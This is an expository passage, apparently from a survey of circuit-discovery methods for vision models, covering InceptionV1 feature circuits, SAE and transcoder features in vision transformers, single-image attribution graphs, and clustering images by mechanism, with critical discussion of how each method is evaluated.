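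## Can a feature or a concept take the place of the class?

A circuit for a whole class depends on which photographs are used and can mix several mechanisms, so researchers may want a narrower target. The oldest approach in circuit research is to choose a single unit inside the network and make explaining its response the task. The inputs remain images, but the metric is the unit's activation instead of a class logit, and the circuit consists of the earlier units that produce this activation.

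### The car detector in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used this approach in *Zoom In* (2020) on InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a middle-to-late layer called mixed4c, they found a unit that responds to cars. To learn how the network computes this response, they looked at the weights between the unit and the layer before it. Activity in an earlier unit raises the car unit's activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights for each pair of units, one per relative position, so the weights also show where the earlier feature has to appear.

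The car detector's activation rises when the region it covers has wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) add in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that the three earlier units with the largest weights to the detector respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

These weights are the same for every image, so a circuit read from them doesn't depend on which photographs someone chose, and nobody has to average scores over a class. Researchers still need images to find out what each unit responds to, and this is most of the work. A reader can't interpret a large weight between unit 237 and unit 447 without knowing what both units respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, explains that this is why researchers often look at the weights of the first layer but rarely at the others. The first layer's inputs are pixels, so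 its weights make sense without further study.

Photographs alone can suggest the wrong description of a unit. One unit in InceptionV1 was most active on pictures of dog heads, but it could have been responding to snouts, or to a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Olah checked this with feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to maximize the unit's activation. The resulting image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head.

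Researchers have to repeat such checks for every unit in the circuit. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. In a talk, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as understood "quite well", including about 80% of the early layers.

### Why small features are easier to test

InceptionV1 also has a family of curve detectors in an earlier layer, mixed3b. Each one responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. For these units, researchers can recover all four things that the IOI task supplied and the class label did not:

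1. They can draw curves of any orientation and radius on any background, which works like a sentence template.
2. Rotating a curve gives a matched image that should no longer activate the unit.
3. The weights depend only on relative position, so a curve in the corner of the picture goes through the same computation as one in the middle.
4. Geometry suggests an algorithm, since a curve consists of short pieces that each follow its direction at that point.

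The weights fit this algorithm. At each point along the curve, a curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors for short pieces in the matching orientation, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. To test their understanding, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of an artificial network by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021). The handmade units responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, a demanding test that few other claims about vision circuits have passed.

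Olah and colleagues note that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights even in curve detectors, and that these units may occasionally respond to something else. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, makes the stronger claim that the units have no meaningful secondary function.

Complex features such as dog heads are harder to test than curves because they are harder to draw. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog from different angles. Another test is to edit the circuit and check whether the network makes the predicted mistakes. When Olah removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals.

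The dog head circuit also shows that a feature, like a class, can have more than one mechanism. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other and then feed units that respond to a head in either direction. Averaging attribution scores over many dog photographs would put both pathways into one circuit, as with the stripes and outlines of the invented zebras. But Olah and colleagues knew what the intermediate units respond to, so they could see that the network handles two cases and then combines them.

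### Curves and positions in a vision transformer

Vision transformers are harder to read this way because a single neuron more often responds to several unrelated things, and attention moves information between patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses SAE features and gradient estimates instead of neurons and weights. To explain a feature, the researchers replace the class logit in their metric with that feature's activation and change nothing else in the method.

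They applied this to a feature in layer 3 that responds to the upper half of a curve. The circuit runs through four layers:

- In layer 0, several features respond to contrasts between colours.
- In layer 1, these contribute to a feature for lines.
- In layer 2, line features contribute to a feature for simple curves.
- In layer 3, curve and line features together activate the target.

Earlier researchers had found the same steps in InceptionV1, from contrast to line and from line to curve. A convolutional network and a transformer therefore seem to build curves in a similar way, although their designs have little in common. Each curve feature in the ViT responded most strongly to a specific angle, and together the features covered the whole range of angles.

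Another circuit leads to a layer 3 feature that is active on the left side of objects. Some layer 0 features respond at narrow locations in the picture, whatever it shows there. They contribute to a layer 1 feature that covers a broader area, which helps the layer 3 feature pick out an object's left side. But one node in the circuit is an error term, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so something without a description also affects the layer 3 feature.

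These circuits are less detailed than those in InceptionV1, since the study averages over positions and leaves out the attention heads. The curve circuit shows that lines contribute to the curve, but not how the lines must be arranged or how attention combines the pieces when a curve crosses several patches.

Transcoders bring back something closer to reading weights. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains why this helps. The transcoder's output adds to the residual stream, so an earlier feature j contributes to a later feature i by

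contribution = z_j · (d_j · e_i),

where z_j is the activation of j, d_j is the direction that j writes to the residual stream, and e_i is the direction that i reads from it. If j has an activation of 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.2, then j adds 0.6 to i. The formula holds when i is among the active features, and it covers the direct route from j to i, without any attention heads in between.

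The product d_j · e_i is fixed after training, like a weight in InceptionV1, but z_j depends on the image, so a strong connection can have no effect on a particular image. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which uses a related kind of transcoder to extract circuits from vision transformers, gives the example of a pathway from "barking" to "dog" that may be present in some dog images and absent in others. The fixed connections show what the model could use, but explaining a particular prediction also requires the activations.

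### Concepts specified by example images

Finding the right unit by hand is slow, so Rajaram and colleagues let researchers specify a concept with a few images. They want to find circuits for intermediate features, which may not correspond to any output of the model. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, scores each pair of units m and n in neighbouring layers by

score(m → n) = |a_m| · ∂‖n‖ / ∂a_m,

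where a_m is the activation of m and ‖n‖ is the overall strength of n's response. This resembles attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value and the later unit's response as the metric. A unit with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 scores 2, while a unit with an activation of 10 and a slope of 0 scores nothing, because n doesn't depend on it.

The search then works as follows.

1. Compute the scores for all pairs of units on each example image, and average them over the images.
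2. In the first layer, keep the k units with the highest total scores towards the next layer.
3. In each later layer, keep the k units that receive the highest total scores from the units already chosen in the layer before.
4. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

Rajaram and colleagues tested this on the car circuit with 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. Together, the images define the concept "car", which has no ImageNet label of its own. With k = 5 and three layers, the resulting circuit had 15 units. It included the car detector and all three earlier units from the manual circuit, although each layer has several hundred units to choose from. The remaining units also responded selectively to cars, so the manual circuit was probably incomplete.

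The circuit's importance was tested by replacing the activations along its paths with those from a picture of bananas while the network processed photographs of sports cars. This changed the network's output more than the same replacement did in circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution to the car classes, or at random.

Rajaram and colleagues ran more detailed interventions on CatFish, a dataset in which every image contains two small ImageNet pictures on a plain background. The label names both, as in "tabby-pajama", and there are 20 pairs made from ten classes. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise the pairs, then searched for the circuit of each single concept using 25 images that show the concept twice, such as two tabby cats.

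They then blocked the paths between the circuit's first two layers. They set the circuit's first-layer units to zero, let the second layer compute its activations, and restored the original values of all second-layer units outside the circuit. If the circuit carries the concept "tabby", accuracy should fall on pairs that contain a tabby cat and stay about the same on other pairs.

Removing the circuits found by Cross-Layer Attribution did much more damage than removing an equal number of highly active units. Removing random units or units chosen for their large weights had almost no effect. A large weight matters little if the earlier unit is inactive on the images in question. The result for large weights doesn't count against the car circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand, because they also studied what the units respond to.

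When Rajaram and colleagues blocked the sports car circuit and showed the network images of a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to all pairs that include a loafer. It apparently still recognised the shoe and had lost only the information about the car. The circuit for a whole pair also consisted largely of units from the circuits for its two objects. Concept circuits therefore explain much of how the network reaches the class for these labels, but the researchers had built the labels out of the concepts.

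A circuit for a concept can also be useful without explaining any class. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 pictures to find a circuit that detects text in CLIP. They wanted CLIP to label traffic lights as red or green even when someone had written the opposite colour on the picture. Removing the text circuit, which made up about 6% of the edges in one layer, raised accuracy on these pictures from 3% to 87%.

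The method keeps the same number of units in every layer, even though a concept may need more units in some layers than in others. It also averages over the example images, so it can mix mechanisms just as a search for a class circuit can. It finds whatever the examples have in common, which for photographs of cars could include roads. Olah and colleagues could rule out some such alternatives with drawn images and feature visualization, but a set of photographs alone doesn't rule them out.

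### Many small circuits for one picture

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a single image and looks for all the concepts the network responds to in it, without asking researchers to name one. Each circuit begins with a root, a unit whose activation on this image ranks in the top 1% across all images in the dataset. The method then works forward through the network, using two scores to decide which units to add.

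The neuron sensitivity score measures how much a unit in the next layer depends on the current one. The researchers set the source unit s to zero, record how far the activation of each target unit t falls, and count increases as zero:

S_NS(s → t) = max(0, a_t − a_t without s) / (sum of these drops over all targets).

Suppose silencing a unit lowers two targets by 3 and 1 and raises a third by 2. Their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Unlike the gradient methods, this method measures the effect of an actual intervention on the image.

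Two units can depend on each other and still respond to different things, so the semantic flow score measures whether they share a concept. It is the fraction of the source unit's most activating images that are also among the target unit's. If 4 of the source's top 10 images appear in the target's top 10, the score is 0.4.

A target joins the circuit if its sensitivity score is exceptionally high compared with other units' scores and its semantic flow score is above the average for its layer. The method then repeats both tests from each new unit. A branch ends when no unit in the next layer passes both, and the circuit is complete when every branch has ended.

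For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, including one each for the background sky, flags and a clock. It can also find what images of different classes have in common. Tanks, minibuses and moving vans shared a wheel circuit, and a daisy and a peacock shared one for patterns that radiate from a centre.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting their units to zero on 100 random ImageNet images. In ResNet-50, the average logit fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 15.7, and zeroing only units outside the circuits left it at 16.1. Results were similar for three other convolutional networks, though the drop was smaller in two of them. For transformers, they measured accuracy instead.

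| Model | Intact | Circuits removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 58.5% | 77.2% |
| Swin Transformer | 81.9% | 36.9% | 81.3% |
| CLIP | 62.2% | 23.8% | 59.8% |

The circuits contain units that matter, but random units are an easy baseline. The roots are unusually active on the image by definition, while many random units may be almost inactive, so removing them would have little effect. Equally active units from outside the circuits would make a fairer comparison. The ViT also stayed correct on more than half of the images without the circuits, so it must be able to use much that the circuits leave out.

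Kwon and colleagues also removed and restored edges in order of score in the last block of ResNet-50. Performance changed slightly faster with Rajaram and colleagues' ranking, but removing the edges of the granular circuits caused a larger drop overall. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections between units appropriate. This is evidence that people can read the circuits, but participants who see only pictures of the units can't tell whether the network uses those units in the way the circuit indicates.

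### Choosing a feature

Feature circuits require someone to decide which feature to explain. A network might recognise zebras using features for stripes, hooves, manes and grass, but researchers who look only for these will miss any features they have no name for.

Going through a layer unit by unit reduces this problem. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a combination they had not expected. Such units seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. But finding them took the slow manual work that automatic methods are meant to avoid.

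Kwon and colleagues avoid the choice by starting from the most active units, but their cutoff determines how many circuits they find. If they started from the top 10% of units instead of the top 1%, they would find more concepts, and some would have less to do with the image. The 17 circuits found for the scoreboard image are therefore not a count of the concepts the network recognised in it. Kwon and colleagues also mention that a single concept may be spread over several circuits.

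### Units with several meanings

A unit makes a poor target if it responds to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows that it responds to cats and cars separately, not to some subtle property they share. A circuit for this unit would have to explain all three responses, much like a circuit for a badly chosen class. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

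The car detector in mixed4c responds to cars alone, but the next layer has no equally clean car detector. Instead, the network spreads the information over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. But anyone who follows the car circuit towards the output has to work out which part of a dog detector's activity represents cars.

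SAEs separate such mixtures into features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. Olah and colleagues had described the curve neurons as spanning the full range of orientations, but Gorton's finding shows that even this family of units, the best studied, had gaps.

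But the features depend on how researchers train the SAE. Gorton examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features, the feature for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. Whether the network "has" a feature for both orientations therefore depends partly on a training setting. Together with Mueller and colleagues' benchmark results, this is a reason not to treat a feature as a natural unit just because an SAE produced it.

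SAE and transcoder features can also miss part of the computation. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced a ViT's MLPs with transcoder features. The model performed almost as well as before when the researchers replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of reproducing what the early layers do with the patches. A feature circuit may therefore be least reliable near the pixels, where an explanation of an image feature has to start.

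### From features to a classification

Even with correct circuits for every feature active on a photograph, researchers wouldn't know why the network chose the label. The granular circuits for the scoreboard show that ResNet-50 responds to sky, flags and a clock, but a network can represent the sky without using it to recognise a scoreboard. A circuit may not even reach the output, because it ends as soon as no further unit passes both tests.

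Kwon and colleagues needed additional interventions to connect their circuits to a label. ResNet-50 had classified a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They measured how the schipperke logit changed when they switched off each circuit in turn, and again when they doubled its activations. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the logit strongly, so that circuit had helped cause the mistake.

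Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's behaviour. They hope that, with enough effort, researchers can break down the larger statements into smaller ones. Doing this for the zebra class would require the circuits for stripes, hooves and other features, and a measure of how much each feature adds to the zebra logit on a given photograph. Researchers would need the class label again for that measure.

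## What does a circuit for a single image explain?

One way to avoid mixing mechanisms is to find a circuit for one photograph at a time. The circuit only has to explain why the model gave that photograph a high score for a particular class. If the photograph shows a zebra, it doesn't matter whether the model recognises other zebras in the same way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Jinyeong Kim and colleagues, presents a method for finding such circuits that starts from the class logit and works backwards through the layers.

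### The residual replacement model

The nodes of the method's graph are SAE features of each layer's residual stream and the SAE's error terms. Edges connect only neighbouring layers. The residual stream carries everything one layer passes to the next, so the graph doesn't need separate nodes for attention heads and MLPs.

Each feature's activation is an average over all positions, so a node for green represents how green the picture is overall. Edges are scored by attribution patching, with each feature's median activation as the reference value. Suppose a feature for green has an activation of 5 and a median of 0. If its slope towards a fruit feature is 0.4, and the fruit feature's slope towards the logit is 0.5, the edge between the two features has an importance of (5 − 0) × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

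The search then works as follows.

1. In the last layer, keep the k features that matter most for the class logit.
2. In the layer before, add up the importance of each feature's edges to the features already kept, and again keep the top k.
3. Repeat this for each earlier layer until the first.

Earlier methods for language models instead scored a feature by its effect through all later features. Suppose feature A adds 3 to the logit, but only through features outside the circuit, while feature B adds 2 through features inside it. The new rule ranks B higher, whereas the older rule ranks A higher even though A would have no connection to the rest of the circuit.

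### Correcting the gradients

The importance estimates depend on gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. One cause is normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 3 and 4 and divides both by their combined length, 5. The first output is 0.6. Doubling both inputs would leave this output unchanged, so if we multiply each input by its gradient, the contributions are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. If we treat the divisor as a fixed number, the contributions are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

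*LibraGrad* (2024) makes this kind of correction throughout a transformer, cutting or rescaling some backward gradient paths so that the contributions add up to the output. Classical convolutional networks already have this property, but several transformer operations break it. The residual replacement model extends the correction to SAE features.

Contributions can add up to the correct total even when individual contributions are wrong. In the example, raising the second input would lower the first output, but the correction gives the second input a contribution of 0. Evidence for the method therefore has to come from the circuits it finds.

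### Scores on 1,500 images

The researchers measured faithfulness on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The basic method in the table uses the older selection rule and uncorrected gradients.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Basic method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| With the new selection rule | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
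| With the new rule and corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the gradients. SAE features also did much better than neurons, which scored only 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4% with the full method. Mueller and colleagues found no such advantage when they tried to locate a task's variables in language models.

These percentages are areas under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The researchers measured faithfulness at eleven sizes, from no features to all of them. A method scores well if its circuits become faithful while they are still small. The score of 94.1% combines the results from all eleven sizes, so it isn't the faithfulness of any particular circuit. The circuits that the researchers explain in words have three features per layer, near the small end of the range, and the score doesn't show how much of the logit those circuits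 keep.

The researchers also counted any faithfulness above 1 as 1, although they considered higher values undesirable. A circuit could therefore leave out features that lower the class logit and still score 1.

To test whether the circuits were necessary, the researchers replaced the circuits' features with median values. This reduced performance by at least 99.6%, again combined over all sizes. Removing random features reduced it by 78% to 90%, so this test hardly separates good circuits from bad ones.

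Neither test shows whether the connections inside the circuit are real. The researchers therefore added a causality score, which measures how far the activations of the circuit's later features fall when its features in one layer are switched off. The average drop was 54.5% for the ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. So the connections are partly real, but a large share of the later features' activation comes from parts of the model outside the circuit.

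They also reimplemented Rajaram and colleagues' Cross-Layer Attribution, which looks for strong connections between layers without considering the class logit. Its causality scores were equal or slightly higher (57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1%), but its faithfulness was only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%. Features can strongly influence each other without much affecting the classification.

### From green to Granny Smith

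The researchers' main example is the Granny Smith circuit, which runs from features for green, round shapes and round fruit to a feature for Granny Smiths in layer 9. That feature combines information about colour and shape and continues to the last layer, where it contributes most to the classification.

To see whether later features were new or continued earlier ones, the researchers compared the features' directions in the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For every pair of neighbouring layers, the circuit included the later-layer feature most similar to a feature in the earlier layer. Much of the circuit therefore consists of the same information passing from layer to layer.

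Some features combine earlier ones. For example, one feature in layer 4 apparently builds on two features in layer 3. Their individual similarities to it are 0.44 and 0.48, but their sum has a similarity of 0.62.

Between layers 8 and 9, the strongest edge does not join the most similar features, and the researchers suggest that the error term contributes significantly there. The Granny Smith feature first appears at this step, so part of what distinguishes a Granny Smith from other round green fruit may lie in activations that the SAE did not capture.

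The circuit also doesn't show how the model combines colour and shape. The model might require both, or it might add up the evidence, so that a very green apple needs less roundness. The edges estimate each feature's contribution to the output for this one picture, where both are present. Testing the model on a red apple and a green cube would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Graffiti on freight cars

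In the circuit for a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, the freight car feature in the last layer has inputs from three features in the previous layer, those for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and tested the model on other images.

They also chose one feature by hand for each of the other six classes with misleading cues, such as the water jet of a fireboat, the label on a hard disc, and the houses and river around a gondola.

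The test comes from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which collected images that show a cue without the object. The test measures the probability, called the AUC, that the model gives a higher class score to an image of the object than to an image with only the cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, so the model ranked the cue-only image higher in 9.6% of comparisons instead of 14.6%, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

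Using seven single images gave about four fifths of the improvement that SpuFix gave. SpuFix, the method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, analyses all the training images of a class. A small loss of accuracy can be a good sign, because a model may get some test images right only because of the surroundings. For example, cropping often removes the object from ImageNet's test pictures of a balance beam or a puck.

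The features may have transferred to other photographs partly because all seven came from layer 9, near the end of the network, where circuits for images of the same class overlap most. Features from an early layer might not have transferred as well.

The SAE also made the transfer more likely. Its features come from training on all of ImageNet, so the graffiti feature already reflected many images before anyone examined the freight car. Analyzing the single photograph picked this feature out of thousands. The experiment doesn't show that the rest of the circuit transfers, for example that wheels and containers matter as much in other photographs. The circuit for a clean freight car would probably not have included the graffiti feature.

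### Circuit tracing in vision-language models

Vision-language models receive text along with the picture, and the text narrows the task. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, which converts a picture into 256 vectors and processes them together with the words. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in the part of the model that handles both.

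To trace a prompt, they run the model once and then fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the picture, the words and the transcoders' errors. The result is an attribution graph for one picture and one text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique on language models, explains that the simplified model matches the original exactly, but only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

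After pruning, a graph usually has up to 2,000 features. Experts look at what each feature responds to and group features with similar functions until they have a circuit of a few labelled nodes. Computing the graph takes about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Collecting the examples the experts need for about 1,000 features takes another 20 hours of GPU time.

Yang and colleagues tested one circuit with the text "This is the planet" and a picture of Mars. They suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and switched on features from the circuit for a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. The text was the same for both pictures and only the planet differed, so the pair resembled the matched sentences of the IOI task. But the researchers judged such changes by inspection, and they say the human effort involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

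A circuit can also fail to show where an error arose, as in their example of a hand with six fingers. The model's answer was five, and the graph contained a path from the appearance of a hand to the number five but no feature for six. Either the image encoder did not pass on information about the extra finger, or the rest of the model did not use it. The transcoders don't cover the encoder, so the graph can't show which happened.

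### Layout and attention

Because effects are averaged over positions, the edge from the wheel feature in the freight car circuit does not show where the wheels are, unlike the weights in InceptionV1's car circuit. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If a feature adds 0.5 to the logit through the patches that show the apple and subtracts 0.5 through those that show leaves, its total effect is zero. The same cancellation can occur over a whole class.

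The averages also merge the class token with the patches, although the two seem to work differently. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* traced the output of each MLP in CLIP back to features from the same and earlier layers. Most of the output at the patches came from features in the same layer, while the output at the class token drew on many earlier layers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed at about 80% when transcoder features replaced all MLPs only at the class token, but dropped when they did so at all positions. The residual replacement model doesn't show when the class token collects information from the patches, and its developers list this as a topic for future research.

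*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also produces maps that show where the evidence for a word lies, but not which features provide it. Each patch gets a single score, which is the sum of the contributions of all features in all layers. The residual replacement model shows the features instead. Keeping both location and features would require a much larger graph.

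Neither the residual replacement model nor the graphs from Gemma explain attention. In the residual replacement model, gradients pass through the attention layers, so the edges include the effect of attention, but no edge shows which head moved the information. The Gemma graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did. A graph of the IOI circuit made this way would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads steered them away from "John".

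### Plausible explanations of single cases

People who interpret a single-image circuit already know the picture and usually the label, so they can easily find an explanation that fits. When Yang and colleagues traced a picture of a sea otter, they found a feature for the Pacific coast from California to Japan and linked it to the animal's habitat. That link may be right, but the feature would have seemed just as fitting in the circuit for a fishing boat.

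The residual replacement study includes a circuit for a street sign. According to its description, the model recognises the writing and the board, combines them with features for signal lights, and predicts "traffic light", which is not the class in the circuit's title. The same features could support a convincing explanation of either class.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* studies how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract concepts, such as a burning face for "angry". The researchers automatically label each feature with the concepts it correlates with, but drop any concept that is absent from the icon. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled "red" if the icon contains red but no circle. This makes the circuit easier to read, but it also ensures that the labels fit the icon, even when the feature has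 other meanings.

The researchers asked annotators to check the links between the important features and the abstract concepts. In 74.6% of the cases with a majority verdict, the annotators saw a specific relation, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the features with the wrong concept. So the links are not arbitrary, but any object in an icon for "angry" is likely to have something to do with anger, whether or not the model uses it. Comparing these links with links from unimportant features in the same icons would have been more informative.

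An explanation becomes more credible when it correctly predicts the effect of a change. The freight-car explanation passed this test: removing the graffiti feature made the model less likely to confuse graffiti with freight cars. For the Granny Smith, one could recolour the apple and check whether the green features and the Granny Smith feature stop activating. A circuit for a single image can suggest such an experiment, but running it requires at least one more image.

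### From many circuits to a general account

With the residual replacement model, finding a circuit takes a few seconds, so 1,000 circuits would take 50 minutes at three seconds per image. Interpreting them takes far longer. With three features in each of eleven layers, 1,000 circuits have up to 33,000 nodes. Many features would recur, but someone still has to work out what each one responds to. The researchers described 200 features per layer, out of thousands in the larger dictionaries.

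*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* does build circuits on this scale, with 1,000 icons in each of three groups. It describes them as useful approximations rather than complete accounts of how the model recognises a concept. In its tests, disturbing the paths that carried half of the estimated contribution made the correct label about seven times less likely, so the circuits contain much of what the model uses to produce that label. But keeping only the circuit was not enough to bring the logit nearly back to normal. The researchers also had to restore 3% to 4% of the highly active features outside it.

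Even perfect circuits for 1,000 zebra photographs would not explain how the model recognises zebras in general. If 600 of the circuits contain a stripe feature and 400 do not, the model may still use the same procedure for every photograph, and the circuits may differ only because no stripes are visible in 400 of the photographs. To find out, researchers would have to compare the circuits and run a transfer test between the two groups.

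## Can images be grouped by mechanism instead of by label?

A circuit for a whole class may merge several mechanisms, while finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 images leaves 1,000 explanations to compare. Researchers can instead define tasks by grouping images that the model processes similarly. They compute a circuit, or at least a vector of attribution scores, for each image, group the images with similar vectors, and then search for one circuit per group. In the invented zebra class, this would ideally separate the close-ups from the herds without anyone having to specify stripes or outlines.

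### How DCD-Cluster forms groups

Rai, Geva and Yao developed this idea for language models after finding that one circuit can cover a mixture of two tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* adds one step to the usual search by splitting the dataset into groups before any averaging. The general approach, data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), does not specify how to form the groups, and DCD-Cluster is one way to do it.

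1. Score every edge on every example with EAP-IG, without averaging. Each example now has a vector with one number per edge, which means tens of thousands of numbers for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. In each vector, mark the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, until they account for 99% of the total. Marked edges count as 1 and all others as 0.
3. Compress each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
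4. Choose the number of groups, K. One option is the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the examples cluster with how tightly randomly scattered points would.
5. Form the groups with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
6. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
7. Test every circuit on every held-out example, including those that belong to other groups.

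With the made-up zebra scores, step 2 sets edges a, c and d to 1 on the close-ups and edges b, c and d to 1 on the herds. Edges a and b therefore distinguish the two kinds of photograph. Edge d is 1 for both, although it raises the zebra logit on close-ups and lowers it on herds. If that were the only difference between the photographs, step 2 would erase it. Rai and colleagues call this step optional and got similar results without it.

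The first six steps always produce K circuits, so only step 7 can provide evidence of different mechanisms. If two groups use different mechanisms, each circuit should do well on its own group and badly on the other. Rai and colleagues compare the results with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

### Results in language models

The first test used mixtures of about 1,000 examples from two to four tasks, with 60% for discovery and the rest for validation and testing. In all three language models, every group contained examples of only one task, although the method did not see the task labels. In GPT-2 small, the method formed four groups of IOI sentences and three of repeated lists. The IOI circuits were faithful on IOI sentences but had faithfulness close to zero on nearly all the lists, and the list circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups of examples worked on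 both tasks.

This was an easy case, since anyone could separate IOI sentences from repeated lists by looking at the words. Variants of one task are harder to separate. The clearest cases are the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For these pairs, all the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

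The circuits separated less clearly than the examples. In four of the seven pairs, different groups' circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, DCD-Cluster did not consistently find more structure than random splitting. So the method works best where the mechanisms differ most, but the evidence for its advantage there comes from only a few pairs.

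When Rai and colleagues tested variants of a single task, they also gave the method the correct number of groups by setting K to the true number of variants. With the gap statistic, the method had chosen a median of 10 groups where there were only two or three variants. K can't be set this way for photographs of zebras, because nobody knows the right number of groups.

A clean group doesn't guarantee a separate mechanism either. In Llama, the prompts with the shortest repeated sequences formed a group almost entirely of their own (199 of 200). Yet the circuit for each of the three sequence lengths transferred to the other two. The attribution vectors reflected a difference between the prompts that did not affect which circuit could explain them.

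Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. They expect that finding meaningful groups may take several rounds of circuit discovery and interpretation. DCD-Cluster also depends on EAP-IG's attribution scores, so if those scores are wrong about which edges matter, the groups may be wrong before the search for circuits begins.

### Earlier groupings of images

Researchers had grouped images by their paths through a network well before this. Yulong Wang, Hang Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They gave each channel a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and trained the gates separately for every image to minimise

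loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 · Σ |λ|,

where pᵢ is the original network's probability for class i, qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place, and λ stands for the gates. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second pushes gates towards zero. On average, 13.5% of the channels remained in use. Switching off only the 1% of these with the largest gates lowered the network's accuracy by about 34 percentage points, so the gates do identify channels that matter.

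The gates for one image form a vector of about 4,000 numbers. When Yulong Wang and colleagues clustered the vectors for images in the class "tench", one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers squatting with their catch. A third contained mostly difficult pictures, including a rotated one. For "acoustic guitar", the supplementary material shows one group of singers on stage and another of guitars from the front.

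The paper describes these groups as following the layout of the pictures. They might also reflect different mechanisms if, for example, the network uses the angler as a cue for the fish. But a network that applied one procedure to every tench could still need different channels for different layouts. When people compared groupings for 100 classes, they found the groups based on gates more consistent in appearance in 52% of comparisons and favoured groups based on ordinary activations in 22%. This is evidence that the gates capture visible similarity, but not that the images in a group share a mechanism. A transfer test would apply the gates from the side views to the pictures of anglers and check whether the network still recognised the fish.

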